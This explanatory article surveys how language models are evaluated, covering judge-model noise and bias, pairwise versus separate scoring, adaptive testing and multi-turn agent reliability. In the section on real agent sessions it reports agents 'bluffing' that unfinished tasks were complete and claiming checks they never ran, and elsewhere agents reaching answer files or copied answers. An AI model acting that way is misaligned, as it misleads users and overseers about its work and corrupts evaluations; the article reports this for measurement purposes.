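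Most of these changes were small. Only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other, and the remaining changes were into or out of a tie. The closest verdicts changed most often. About 43% of tied prompts changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% of prompts with the clearest verdicts.

Yorke chose two models that were nearly level on Arena-Hard, so a less evenly matched pair would probably produce fewer changes. Yorke also cites work by Krishna Chytanya Ayyagari in which four judges changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts over ten reruns. The 21.2% is therefore not a typical error rate for model judges.

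A one-point change in score can shift a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. When Yorke used Arena-Hard's scoring method to rank GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models, it came 11th, 7th and 11th in the three runs.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Yorke also ran the judge with different instructions. One set put factual and technical accuracy first. Another described every prompt as a coding task, though only 253 of the 500 were. A third asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped the instructions to write an answer first and look for mistakes.

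Some outcomes would have changed even with the same instructions, so Yorke subtracted the average rerun rate of the two set-ups from the share of outcomes that differed between them. The table lists the remainder as the excess.

| Instructions | Change in score | Outcomes that differ from default | Excess, in points | Outcomes that change on a rerun | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | | | | 21.2% | 18.5% |
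| Coding description | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Verdict alone | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 | 5.6% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy first, verdict alone | −4.0 | 46.6% | 35.0 | 2.0% | 52.7% |

Putting accuracy first changed more outcomes than a rerun did but barely changed the score. Changing the judge had a similar effect. In an earlier set of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 gave almost the same score but different outcomes on 38.3% of prompts.

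The judges that gave only a verdict were the most repeatable, but they also called far more ties. Their repeatability is not evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always chose the first answer would also give the same result on every run, a tie on every prompt after averaging over both answer orders.

Yorke had no human verdicts to show which set-up was best, but could check a few answers directly. On one programming prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three worked examples in the question and o3-mini's passed them all. The default judge still gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. It reversed that verdict on a later run, and a judge given the accuracy-first instructions also favoured o3-mini's program. One case can't show how often this happens, but anyone using individual verdicts to train a model or approve a release could be relying on mistakes like this one.

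### Does comparing answers exaggerate small differences?

A judge can also score each answer separately, which removes the problem of order. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also makes the judge harder to distract. They used four open-weight judges from the Llama and Qwen families, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with at least 70 billion.

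For each pair of answers from MT-bench, the researchers recorded which one the judge preferred. They then told OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic while keeping the facts and any mistakes, and checked whether the rewritten answer now won.

| Change to the losing answer | Preference reversed, pairwise | Preference reversed, separate scores |
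|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More sycophantic | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The larger judges were not consistently harder to distract. Llama 3.3 70B reversed 37.8% of its pairwise preferences, compared with 32.8% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

Some of these reversals may not be mistakes. The instructions for the "sycophantic" rewrite specified a polite, accommodating and encouraging tone, which a reader might reasonably prefer on an open-ended question. Some preferences might also have reversed after a neutral rewrite or a rerun, and the percentages don't separate those reversals from ones caused by style.

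Tripathi and colleagues found clearer evidence in a second experiment, in which they told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed formatting rules that software could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. When two answers followed every rule, the judges gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases if they scored them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons.

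Separate scoring also picked out answers that broke the rules, so equal scores probably don't just mean that a judge missed differences. The separate scores stayed reliable when the researchers made the rule-breaking answers more assertive, but pairwise judgements became much less accurate, especially when an answer broke only one or two of the three rules.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar gap between choices and scores. The study used two small OpenAI models as judges, GPT-4o mini from July 2024 and GPT-4.1 mini from April 2025. On each of 29 tasks, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times and separately scored each answer 50 times on a ten-point scale.

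On average, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons disagreed with its own most common verdict on that task. The mean gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1 mini, yet the judges still usually chose a winner. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise comparison can turn a weak or non-existent difference into an apparently clear result.

The weak differences may still be real. Yagubyan tested whether one model's answers scored significantly higher across all 29 tasks, so clear wins for each model on different tasks could cancel out. A single score typically varied by about 0.6 points between runs. With 50 scores for each answer, the gap on one task would have a standard error of about 0.12, which makes a difference of 0.36 hard to attribute to chance. Both sets of answers also averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score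 higher.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces noise. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to about 90%, and of eleven runs to 95%. Setting the temperature to zero also helped, but GPT-4.1 mini's verdict still differed from its own majority verdict in 7.9% of comparisons.

Repeating a comparison doesn't remove a judge's consistent bias. GPT-4o mini preferred the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan calls this position bias, but acknowledges that GPT-4o mini had also written the A answers, so it may have been favouring its own work. The two judges also disagreed on seven of the 29 tasks, even after 50 comparisons each.

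### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A judge's verdicts can form the rock–paper–scissors pattern described earlier, which researchers call non-transitive. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of comparisons. The ranking then depends entirely on which model is the baseline:

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
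| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Xu and colleagues looked for such patterns among 20 models on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4-Turbo as the main judge. They found no circle in the models' overall win rates when they had each pair judged in both orders. When they had each pair judged only once, in a random order, they found one: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B.

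The baseline can matter even when the results don't form a complete circle. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won 50% of the comparisons between them, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. The two models therefore tie if either one is the baseline, but GPT-4-Turbo leads if the baseline is Claude 3 Opus.

When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only four models kept the same rank throughout. This is a strict test, because a single swap between neighbours changes both models' ranks. Chance variation in the verdicts would also change the ranks of closely matched models, even if the judge's underlying preferences were consistent.

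On individual instructions, the rate of non-transitivity depends heavily on how researchers count ties. When near-equal preferences counted as ties, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three similar models were non-transitive on 8.5% of instructions, including cases where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. Without the tie category, the figure was 2.9%.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a much higher figure, 68%, for Qwen2.5-Max in *ELSPR*. They counted the share of answers in a loop of preferences, and treated a pair as tied whenever the model's preference changed after the two answers were swapped. A loop could therefore consist mostly of ties and include many answers to the same question. They also trained a smaller judge on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts. Removing the verdicts that caused loops from the training data lowered the smaller judge's figure from 64% to 51%, but raised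 its agreement with people by only 0.6 points.

Asking the judge to reason first didn't solve the problem either. In the test with three similar models, it reduced position bias but raised the number of inconsistent instructions from 68 to 153.

Xu and colleagues instead recommend a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry ranking. This removes the dependence on one baseline, though the result can still depend on which models take part. They compared the resulting ranking with Arena's style-controlled ranking from September 2024. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so their published correlations translate into numbers of pairs in the opposite order:

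| Method | No length correction | With length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Round-robin | 30 | 13 |

The round-robin corrected four or five pairs, while adjusting for answer length corrected 17 or 18. Much of that larger gain may come from using Arena's ranking as the reference, since it had already been adjusted for style.

A round-robin needs many more comparisons than a fixed baseline, so Xu and colleagues also tried a method that needs fewer, based on Swiss-system tournaments. A new model first meets a random opponent, then the remaining opponents closest to its estimated strength. Joining a leaderboard of 20 models takes five opponents instead of 20. The rankings agreed with Arena's almost as well as the full round-robin's did.

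### Can past votes predict new ones?

Arena introduced AutoEval in July 2026 to give new models a provisional score before enough people have voted. Arena's *autoeval scores* explains that it uses a reward model, a model trained on millions of past votes to score replies as visitors would. AutoEval works in four steps:

1. Take a real prompt and one model's reply from a live comparison.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompt.
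3. Score both replies and convert the difference into a probability that the new model wins.
4. Combine these predicted votes with human votes for the other models, then calculate the usual Arena score.

The reward model scores each reply separately, so the order of the replies can't affect the result. Its preferences on a single prompt also can't form a cycle, because the scores rank the replies.

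Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its AutoEval rankings correlated with human rankings at above 0.98. In head-to-head comparisons of more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the right winner over 90% of the time when the gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15. A 10-point lead on Arena's scale means winning only about 51.4% of votes, so AutoEval could usually detect even small differences between models.

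This is good evidence that AutoEval can predict where Arena's visitors will place a new model. But a high correlation still leaves room for errors among closely ranked models. In a ranking of 40 models, a Spearman correlation (a common measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.98 allows a typical error of about two places. *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested another automatic system on 66 models and found a correlation of up to 97% with human judgements, which leaves room for similar errors.

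The correlation is also weak evidence that individual predictions are accurate, because errors can cancel out over many votes, as they did in Yorke's study. Arena says its reward model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than judges such as GPT-5, but doesn't give the accuracy itself. Arena also warns that preferences change over time, so a reward model needs regular retraining. The test covered models released before AutoEval appeared on the leaderboard, but companies may now try to tune their models to score well on AutoEval.

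Above all, the correlation can't show that visitors choose the better answer. If they reward flattery or confident mistakes, a judge that accurately predicts their votes will too. Checking for this requires answers whose correctness can be independently verified. For example, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, an earlier paper by Arena researchers Frick, Li and colleagues, combines 16,038 human preferences with a separate set of 81,760 replies marked right or wrong, so an evaluator can measure both how well a judge predicts votes and how well it recognises correct answers.

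## What do long conversations and multi-step tasks reveal?

Most of the votes and model judgements described so far concern a single reply. But an agent that repairs a program may take dozens of steps, each depending on the ones before it, so even a low error rate per step can make failure likely. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

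That figure holds only if the model can't repair its mistakes. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the model's chance of completing the task rises to 90%.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the model makes a mistake on 0.2% of the steps in half of its tasks and on 1.8% in the other half. The average error rate is still 1%, but the model completes 82% of the easier tasks and 16% of the harder ones, or 49% overall.

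The 99% may not hold in a long task either. An evaluator who measures it on separate questions, as a static benchmark does, gives the model a fresh start each time. In a long task, the model works from its own earlier output, mistakes included, and may do worse on step 60 than it would on the same step alone. Finding this out takes a multi-step test. (The next section covers adaptive tests and tournaments, the other kinds of sequential evaluation.)

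### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The same multiplication gives pass^k (all k attempts at a task succeed) and pass@k (at least one does). If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.8 and five attempts, pass^5 is 33% and pass@5 is 99.97%. Evaluators need to calculate both for each task before averaging. A model that always completes half its tasks and completes the rest 60% of the time also averages 80%, but its pass^5 is 54%. (If the event being counted is a harmful action, pass@k measures the risk, as a later section explains.)

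Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which Rabanser's group runs, covers 15 agents on two benchmarks. It reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Its published scores allow a rough estimate of the gap for two attempts. If s is an agent's average success rate and c its average consistency, using the (2p − 1)² formula from the first section, then

pass^2 = s − (1 − c)/4

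pass@2 = s + (1 − c)/4

The most accurate agent succeeds 80% of the time with a consistency of 0.85, so in two attempts at each task it would succeed both times on about 76% of tasks and at least once on 84%. For the least consistent agent, which has a success rate of 50% and a consistency of 0.55, those figures are 39% and 62%. An agent can also be consistent because it keeps failing. The weakest agent has a consistency of 0.80 because it reliably fails most of its tasks.

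According to Princeton researchers, accuracy has climbed steadily over 24 months while reliability has improved only slightly. On GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Overall reliability has improved slowly partly because the score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most agents already score close to the maximum on robustness.

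METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it would complete about half of tasks that long. Its 80% horizon was only about 3 hours, so someone who needs four successes in five has to give the model tasks about a fifth as long.

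If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of just over 5 hours. The reported 80% horizon is lower, which suggests that some fairly short tasks are difficult for reasons other than their length. The comparison is approximate because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Like the averages in the first section, an 80% horizon doesn't show whether the model fails the same tasks every time.

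### What happens when a request arrives in pieces?

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested models by splitting 600 instructions from static benchmarks into pieces that a user reveals bit by bit. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready and then supplies the facts one at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours instead of the correct five.

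GPT-4o mini played the user, choosing the piece that fitted best at each point and rewording it without changing its content. The harness marked each full answer the model under test gave. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out, so the model could have several attempts at right-or-wrong tasks.

The researchers tested 15 models, including o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original message, a single message listing all the pieces of the instruction, and a conversation with at most one new piece per turn. The list was a control because it used the split wording but gave the model everything at once. The table averages the paper's scores over the 15 models, except for summaries, where it averages over 13.

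| Task | Original message | All pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a Python function | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Writing a database query | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 |
| Choosing commands for software tools | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 |
| School mathematics | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 |
| Describing a table of data | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Summarising about 20 documents | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 |

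Scores fell in 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task when models received the pieces one per turn. When they received the pieces in a list, they kept an average of 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

The paper's abstract gives an average relative drop of 39%, meaning that models kept an average of 61% of their original score on each task. A figure caption gives 35%, and the main text doesn't explain the difference. The caption may refer to percentage points, since the average on the four right-or-wrong tasks fell from 84% to 49%. The introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which doesn't match the averages in the results.

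### Less able or less reliable?

Laban and Hayashi also used the ten runs of each instruction to measure two kinds of decline. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is close to the model's best result, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the pieces came one per turn, aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a good and a bad run of the same instruction reached about 50 points. They conclude that the decline was mainly in reliability.

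On right-or-wrong tasks, aptitude and unreliability are less distinct than they sound. Suppose a model's chance of success on every instruction falls from 90% to 60%. At least two of ten runs will almost always succeed, so its aptitude stays near 100. Its unreliability, calculated with the usual interpolation between scores, rises from about 30 to about 96. The finding therefore means models could usually still solve a split instruction but did so less often. They behaved more like Model A in the first section, which can fail any item on a given run, than like Model B, which always fails the same items.

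Setting the temperature to zero cut unreliability to 3 points for GPT-4o and 7 for GPT-4o mini when they received the original message. In the split conversations, unreliability was still about 30 points for both models, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

Three further experiments help to explain the loss:

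- The researchers split 31 instructions into anything from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini already became much less reliable with two pieces, and adding more made little difference. If each turn added the same independent risk of error, eight pieces should have been much worse than two.
- Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59% to 77%. When it received the same pieces as a list at the start, it scored 91%. The remaining gap suggests that the earlier exchanges, including the model's own wrong answers, were still getting in the way.
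- In a translation task, where each turn added two more sentences, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini lost accuracy. New sentences left the earlier translations valid, whereas a new fact in the snowball problem changes the whole answer.

These results fit the paper's explanation that models answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely too heavily on what they have already written. They also suggest that the loss depends more on when the model receives information than on how long the conversation is.

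The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2025, so the 39% is not an estimate for current models.

### Offering medical answers one at a time

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.2, on multiple-choice questions from MedQA (based on US medical licensing exams) and MedMCQA (based on Indian medical entrance exams), along with difficult real cases from medical journals (JAMA CC).

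Their method would begin the earlier question about the Earth's atmosphere by having the model choose between nitrogen and oxygen. If it chose nitrogen, the next message would let it keep that answer or switch to carbon dioxide, and the one after that would offer argon. The model scores only if it keeps nitrogen throughout. A switch ends the conversation, so the model can't return to nitrogen.

Average accuracy fell from 57% to 41% on MedQA, from 59% to 42% on MedMCQA and from 53% to 39% on JAMA CC when models compared the answer options separately instead of all at once. Guo and colleagues call this loss the conversation tax. A model with a fixed order of preference would get the same score in both formats, because an option it prefers to all the others also wins each separate comparison.

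Three models account for more than half of the average loss. Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all ended at about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets. Those scores are close to the chances of winning four coin tosses in a row (6.25%) and three in a row (12.5%). The smaller Qwen 3 4B scored 57% on MedQA. Guo and colleagues treat the collapse as a severe failure of the models, but a mismatch between the harness and these models could also produce near-random answers. Without these three models, the average loss is 7 to 10 points, depending on the benchmark.

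In a second test, the researchers replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", and the model had to keep choosing that option as they presented wrong ones. In a third, they let the model reject one wrong option and then offered either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table gives the MedQA results as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, all options at once | Accuracy, one at a time | Kept "None of the above" | Accepted a correct suggestion | Accepted a wrong suggestion |
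|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 93.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 41.0 | 92.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 32.7 | 91.8 | 38.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 |
| Average of 17 models | 57.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 | 65.7 | 36.3 |

The paper reports that abstention, meaning a correct choice of "None of the above", fell by an average of 32 to 37 points. But it measures this drop from the models' accuracy on the original questions, which included the correct answer. A fair baseline would be how often the models chose "None of the above" when they saw all the wrong options at once. The paper notes that several models were already near or below chance on that test. The final abstention rates are low, but it is unclear how much of the problem comes from the conversation.

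Most of the 30 points GPT-5.2 lost on MedQA probably came from its first choice, before the user had suggested any alternative. After rejecting one wrong option, it accepted the next only 4.2% of the time. If that rate held in later turns, those turns would account for no more than about 10 of the 30 points.

Guo and colleagues say a model is "blind switching" if it gives up a correct abstention about as readily for a wrong suggestion as for the right one. They say most models tend towards this, but the two rates are nearly equal for only about five of the 17, namely the three Qwen 3 models and two very small ones. The others could partly tell good suggestions from bad, but many of them accepted bad ones far too often. On the difficult JAMA CC cases, GPT-4o switched to 94% of correct suggestions and 53% of wrong ones. GPT-5.2 did better, switching to 93% and 20%.

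### Are simulated conversations realistic?

Neither study involved real users. Laban and Hayashi inspected several hundred conversations and found that the simulated user or the marking software made errors in fewer than 5% of them. Those errors put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of the conversations, too few to explain a 39% drop. But this only shows that the software followed its script, and real people may behave differently.

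Laban and Hayashi think their results probably understate the problem, because the simulated user always supplies every necessary fact and never gives up. But the results could also overstate it, because a real user who sees a wrong answer can point out the mistake or explain that more details are coming, whereas the simulated user mostly just reveals the next piece. They acknowledge that splitting requests into such small pieces is artificial, but the loss with only two pieces suggests that the small size of the pieces isn't the main cause.

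Simulated users can cause other problems in agent tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether three agents leaked data in 12 everyday tasks. None was fully correct and safe in every scenario. The institutes also found gaps in the automated judging, simulated users that switched roles, and behaviour that showed awareness of the simulation.

### Measuring real agent sessions

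Arena studies people who bring their own work to its agents, rather than simulated users. In one week, it recorded 160,480 tasks, and sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session, so differences between users and tasks should average out. A model's score on each measure is its average result minus the equally weighted average for all models. In August 2026, for example, Claude Opus 5 had a "net improvement" of 12.19% (Arena, 2026).

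At launch in June 2026, Arena used five measures:

- whether the user marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it
- how many attempts the agent needed to recover from a failed command in Bash, a text-based way of controlling a computer
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist

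Arena has since replaced two of these definitions because they rewarded the wrong thing. The third measure counted only the turns after a correction, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Since September, Arena has assessed every turn it can judge. The fourth measure covered only sessions with a failed command, so flawless work earned no credit. It could also count an unrelated successful command after the failure as a recovery. In October, Arena began measuring failures per command instead and noted that many models' scores had shifted. The agents hadn't changed, so their scores were sensitive to how Arena defined success.

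Random assignment can't correct a measure like the old recovery score, because the model affects which sessions contain a failed command. A careful agent might fail only on the hardest commands and then take longer to recover than a careless agent that makes trivial mistakes.

User approval has a different weakness, which is that people can't always check the work. Arena found that agents sometimes presented a task as complete when they had left part of it undone, a behavior Arena calls "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may mark the task as a success. Arena uses its Alignment Index to check for such failures directly. Across 90,000 sessions with 27 models, Arena found cases where even leading models claimed to have done checks they had never done.

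The choice of measures also affects which model ranks first. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions by 22 November. It combines task completion, praise, response to corrections and reliable use of Bash. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was ahead on task completion by 1,346 to 1,338.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When an agent fails a long task, the fault may lie with the model, the tools, the simulated user or the marking. Princeton found that agents had failed every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet because its own software was missing a component. Successes can also mislead, since some agents could reach a file containing the correct answers and others went straight to websites that had copies of them. Princeton has since fixed these faults.

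Evaluators can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time, as Laban and Hayashi did when they gave the model the same pieces in a single list. In an agent task, evaluators could save the state after each step, correct the first mistake and let the model continue from there. If the model usually finishes the task with the correction but not without it, the early mistake caused the failure. If it still fails, the later steps are too hard for it or something in the set-up is broken.

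## What is gained when each result decides the next question or opponent?

Evaluators use adaptive tests and tournaments mainly to save work. A static benchmark gives every model thousands of items, including many that a strong model will almost certainly get right or a weak one get wrong. The evaluator learns little from those answers.

### How an adaptive test works

Adaptive tests use item response theory, the method from educational testing that Land and Bikel used to find wrong labels. In its two-parameter version, each model has an ability θ, and each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a right answer is

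P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the item as the opponent. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a larger a makes that chance rise more sharply with ability. Evaluators calculate a and b in advance from the answers that many other models, or people, gave to the same items. The test then repeats four steps:

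1. Calculate the information each unused item would give at the current ability estimate, which is a² × P × (1 − P), and pick the item with the most.
2. Put that item to the model and mark the answer.
3. Update the ability estimate.
4. Stop if the estimate is precise enough or the test has reached its maximum length.

Take an invented test with four items and a starting estimate of 0:

| Item | Discrimination | Difficulty | Information at 0 | Information at 0.49 | Information at 0.25 |
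|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 | used | used |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.49 | used |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

One common way to update the estimate starts from the assumption that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable ability after some answers is then the θ that satisfies

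θ = a₁(x₁ − P₁) + a₂(x₂ − P₂) + …

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each P depends on θ, so software finds the solution by trial.

Item 1 gives the most information at the start. If the model gets it right, the estimate rises to 0.49, and item 2 becomes the best choice. Item 4's difficulty is closer to the new estimate, but its discrimination is so low that it would add almost no information. If the model gets item 2 wrong, the estimate falls to 0.25, and item 3 comes next. Getting item 3 right raises the estimate only to 0.34, because the item is easy and the model already had about an 87% chance of answering it correctly.

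The standard error of the estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the total information. After these three items it is 0.91, far too large to be useful. Reaching 0.3 would take at least 20 items as good as item 1, and reaching 0.1 would take 178.

### How many items does this save?

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann et al., 2025) applies the two-parameter formula to language models and gives every model a test of the same length. ATLAS, the system described in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang et al., 2026), stops when the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. It also gives each item a third parameter, the chance that even a very weak model will get it right, for example by guessing. Hofmann and colleagues focus on models still in training and calculated item parameters from 102 models, while Li and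 colleagues used more than 3,000 finished models.

The table shows how far ATLAS's estimates at its strictest threshold (0.1) were from the results on the full item bank, compared with estimates from 100 randomly drawn items.

| Benchmark | Items ATLAS used, on average | Ability error: ATLAS, random | Accuracy error in points: ATLAS, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 70 | 0.155, 0.167 | 4.8, 4.9 |
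| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 48 | 0.064, 0.103 | 2.3, 2.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 41 | 0.157, 0.240 | 2.0, 2.4 |

The 41 items on HellaSwag are less than 1% of its bank of 5,600, but 100 random items would estimate a model's percentage score with about the same precision. Most of the reduction therefore comes from accepting a less precise estimate, and choosing items adaptively cuts the number by a further factor of about 1.4 to 2.4. The error of nearly five points on WinoGrande is also larger than many gaps between models on a leaderboard.

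ATLAS does better at estimating ability, which Li and colleagues consider a more useful measure than accuracy. When they split each benchmark into random halves, rankings by ability agreed more closely between the halves than rankings by accuracy did, although the gain ranged from 0.038 on WinoGrande to only 0.002 on HellaSwag. Two models with the same accuracy on WinoGrande, 83.3%, had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. Li and colleagues explain that the first did better on hard items, which also discriminate more. Under the two-parameter formula, only the discrimination matters, because right answers to hard and easy items count equally if the items discriminate equally. An ability estimate still combines all the answers into one number, with weights that depend on how well each item separated earlier models.

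Item parameters can go out of date. Li and colleagues calculated them for the ARC science questions from models released before May 2024, then tested 322 later models. With the strictest threshold, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random instead of by release date.

The best evidence on how many items Fluid Benchmarking's method saves comes from safety tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to six safety benchmarks and compared its rankings of ten held-out models with those from the full tests. Wherever a rank correlation of 0.90 was attainable, the method reached it with at least 80% fewer items, and with 99.9% fewer on AIR-Bench 2024. A correlation of 0.90 among ten models still allows a typical error of more than one place in the ranking.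 These savings aren't directly comparable with ATLAS's, because the two studies used different benchmarks and measures of error.

An adaptive test can also use unpublished questions. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models with a confidential bank of 2,815 medical questions, whose parameters were estimated from the answers of more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. Each model answered the full bank and, separately, took an adaptive test that stopped when the standard error of its ability estimate reached 0.3. The adaptive test used about 37 questions, or 1.3% of the bank, and its ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

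The models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than 120 billion, so a high correlation was fairly easy to reach. If two models' ability estimates each have a standard error of 0.3, they must differ by about 0.83 to be significantly different at the 5% level. That gap is most of a standard deviation among the medical students on this scale. A test of this length can sort models into broad groups, which suits the screening that Zheng and colleagues propose, but it can't distinguish models of similar ability.

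### What a cheaper estimate leaves out

Estimating a model's average score from fewer items doesn't show the differences between categories that the average hides. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 items covering 314 categories of risk. Cutting 99.9% of the items leaves about six, which may be enough to rank ten models roughly but can cover at most six categories if each item belongs to one.

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that ability estimates show differences that ordinary scores hide. On one benchmark of 1,000 hostile prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers point out that scores of 95.7% and 99.9% look similar but can correspond to abilities nearly five units apart. Counting failures shows the difference just as clearly, since the model that scored 95.7% gave 43 unsafe replies and the other gave one, and reading those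 43 replies also shows what went wrong.

Adaptive tests are particularly poor at finding unexpected failures on easy items. For a model with an ability of 2, item 3 in the invented test would give about 0.02 units of information, compared with 0.56 for an equally discriminating item at the model's own level, so the software would hardly ever choose it. Li and colleagues also removed items that more than 95% of models got right before they began. Both decisions make sense for estimating ability, but a strong model that fails a handful of very easy questions could finish the test without being asked any of them.

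The items the software tends to select may also be the least stable. An item gives the most information when models of a certain ability have a 50% chance of getting it right. This could mean that half of them always know the answer, or that each is more or less guessing. Parupudi's harness study suggests that guessing or sensitivity to the set-up is common, since the items that best separated strong models from weak ones were unstable for nearly all models.

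An evaluator can use some of the questions saved to check which answers stay the same when the wording changes. Asking 41 HellaSwag items in ten wordings each would take 410 questions, still only 7% of the bank.

### Why is it risky to stop when a lead appears?

ATLAS stops when its estimate is precise enough. Stopping when one model seems to be winning produces false leads, though it is more tempting. Even if two models are equally good, one will usually be ahead by chance, and the size of the lead will keep changing as results come in. Each extra check makes it more likely that a chance lead will look "significant" at some point, and an evaluator who stops at the first such lead stops when it is unusually large.

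In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items to measure how repeated checks of the results affect the rate of false claims. When they checked once, at a time fixed in advance, standard methods with a 5% error limit made a false claim in fewer than 4% of runs. When they checked 200 times, at least one check produced a false claim in 30% of runs with one standard test and 51% with another. Exact ties are the worst case; with gaps of 0.4 percentage points between the models, the rates were 4.6% and 11.7%.

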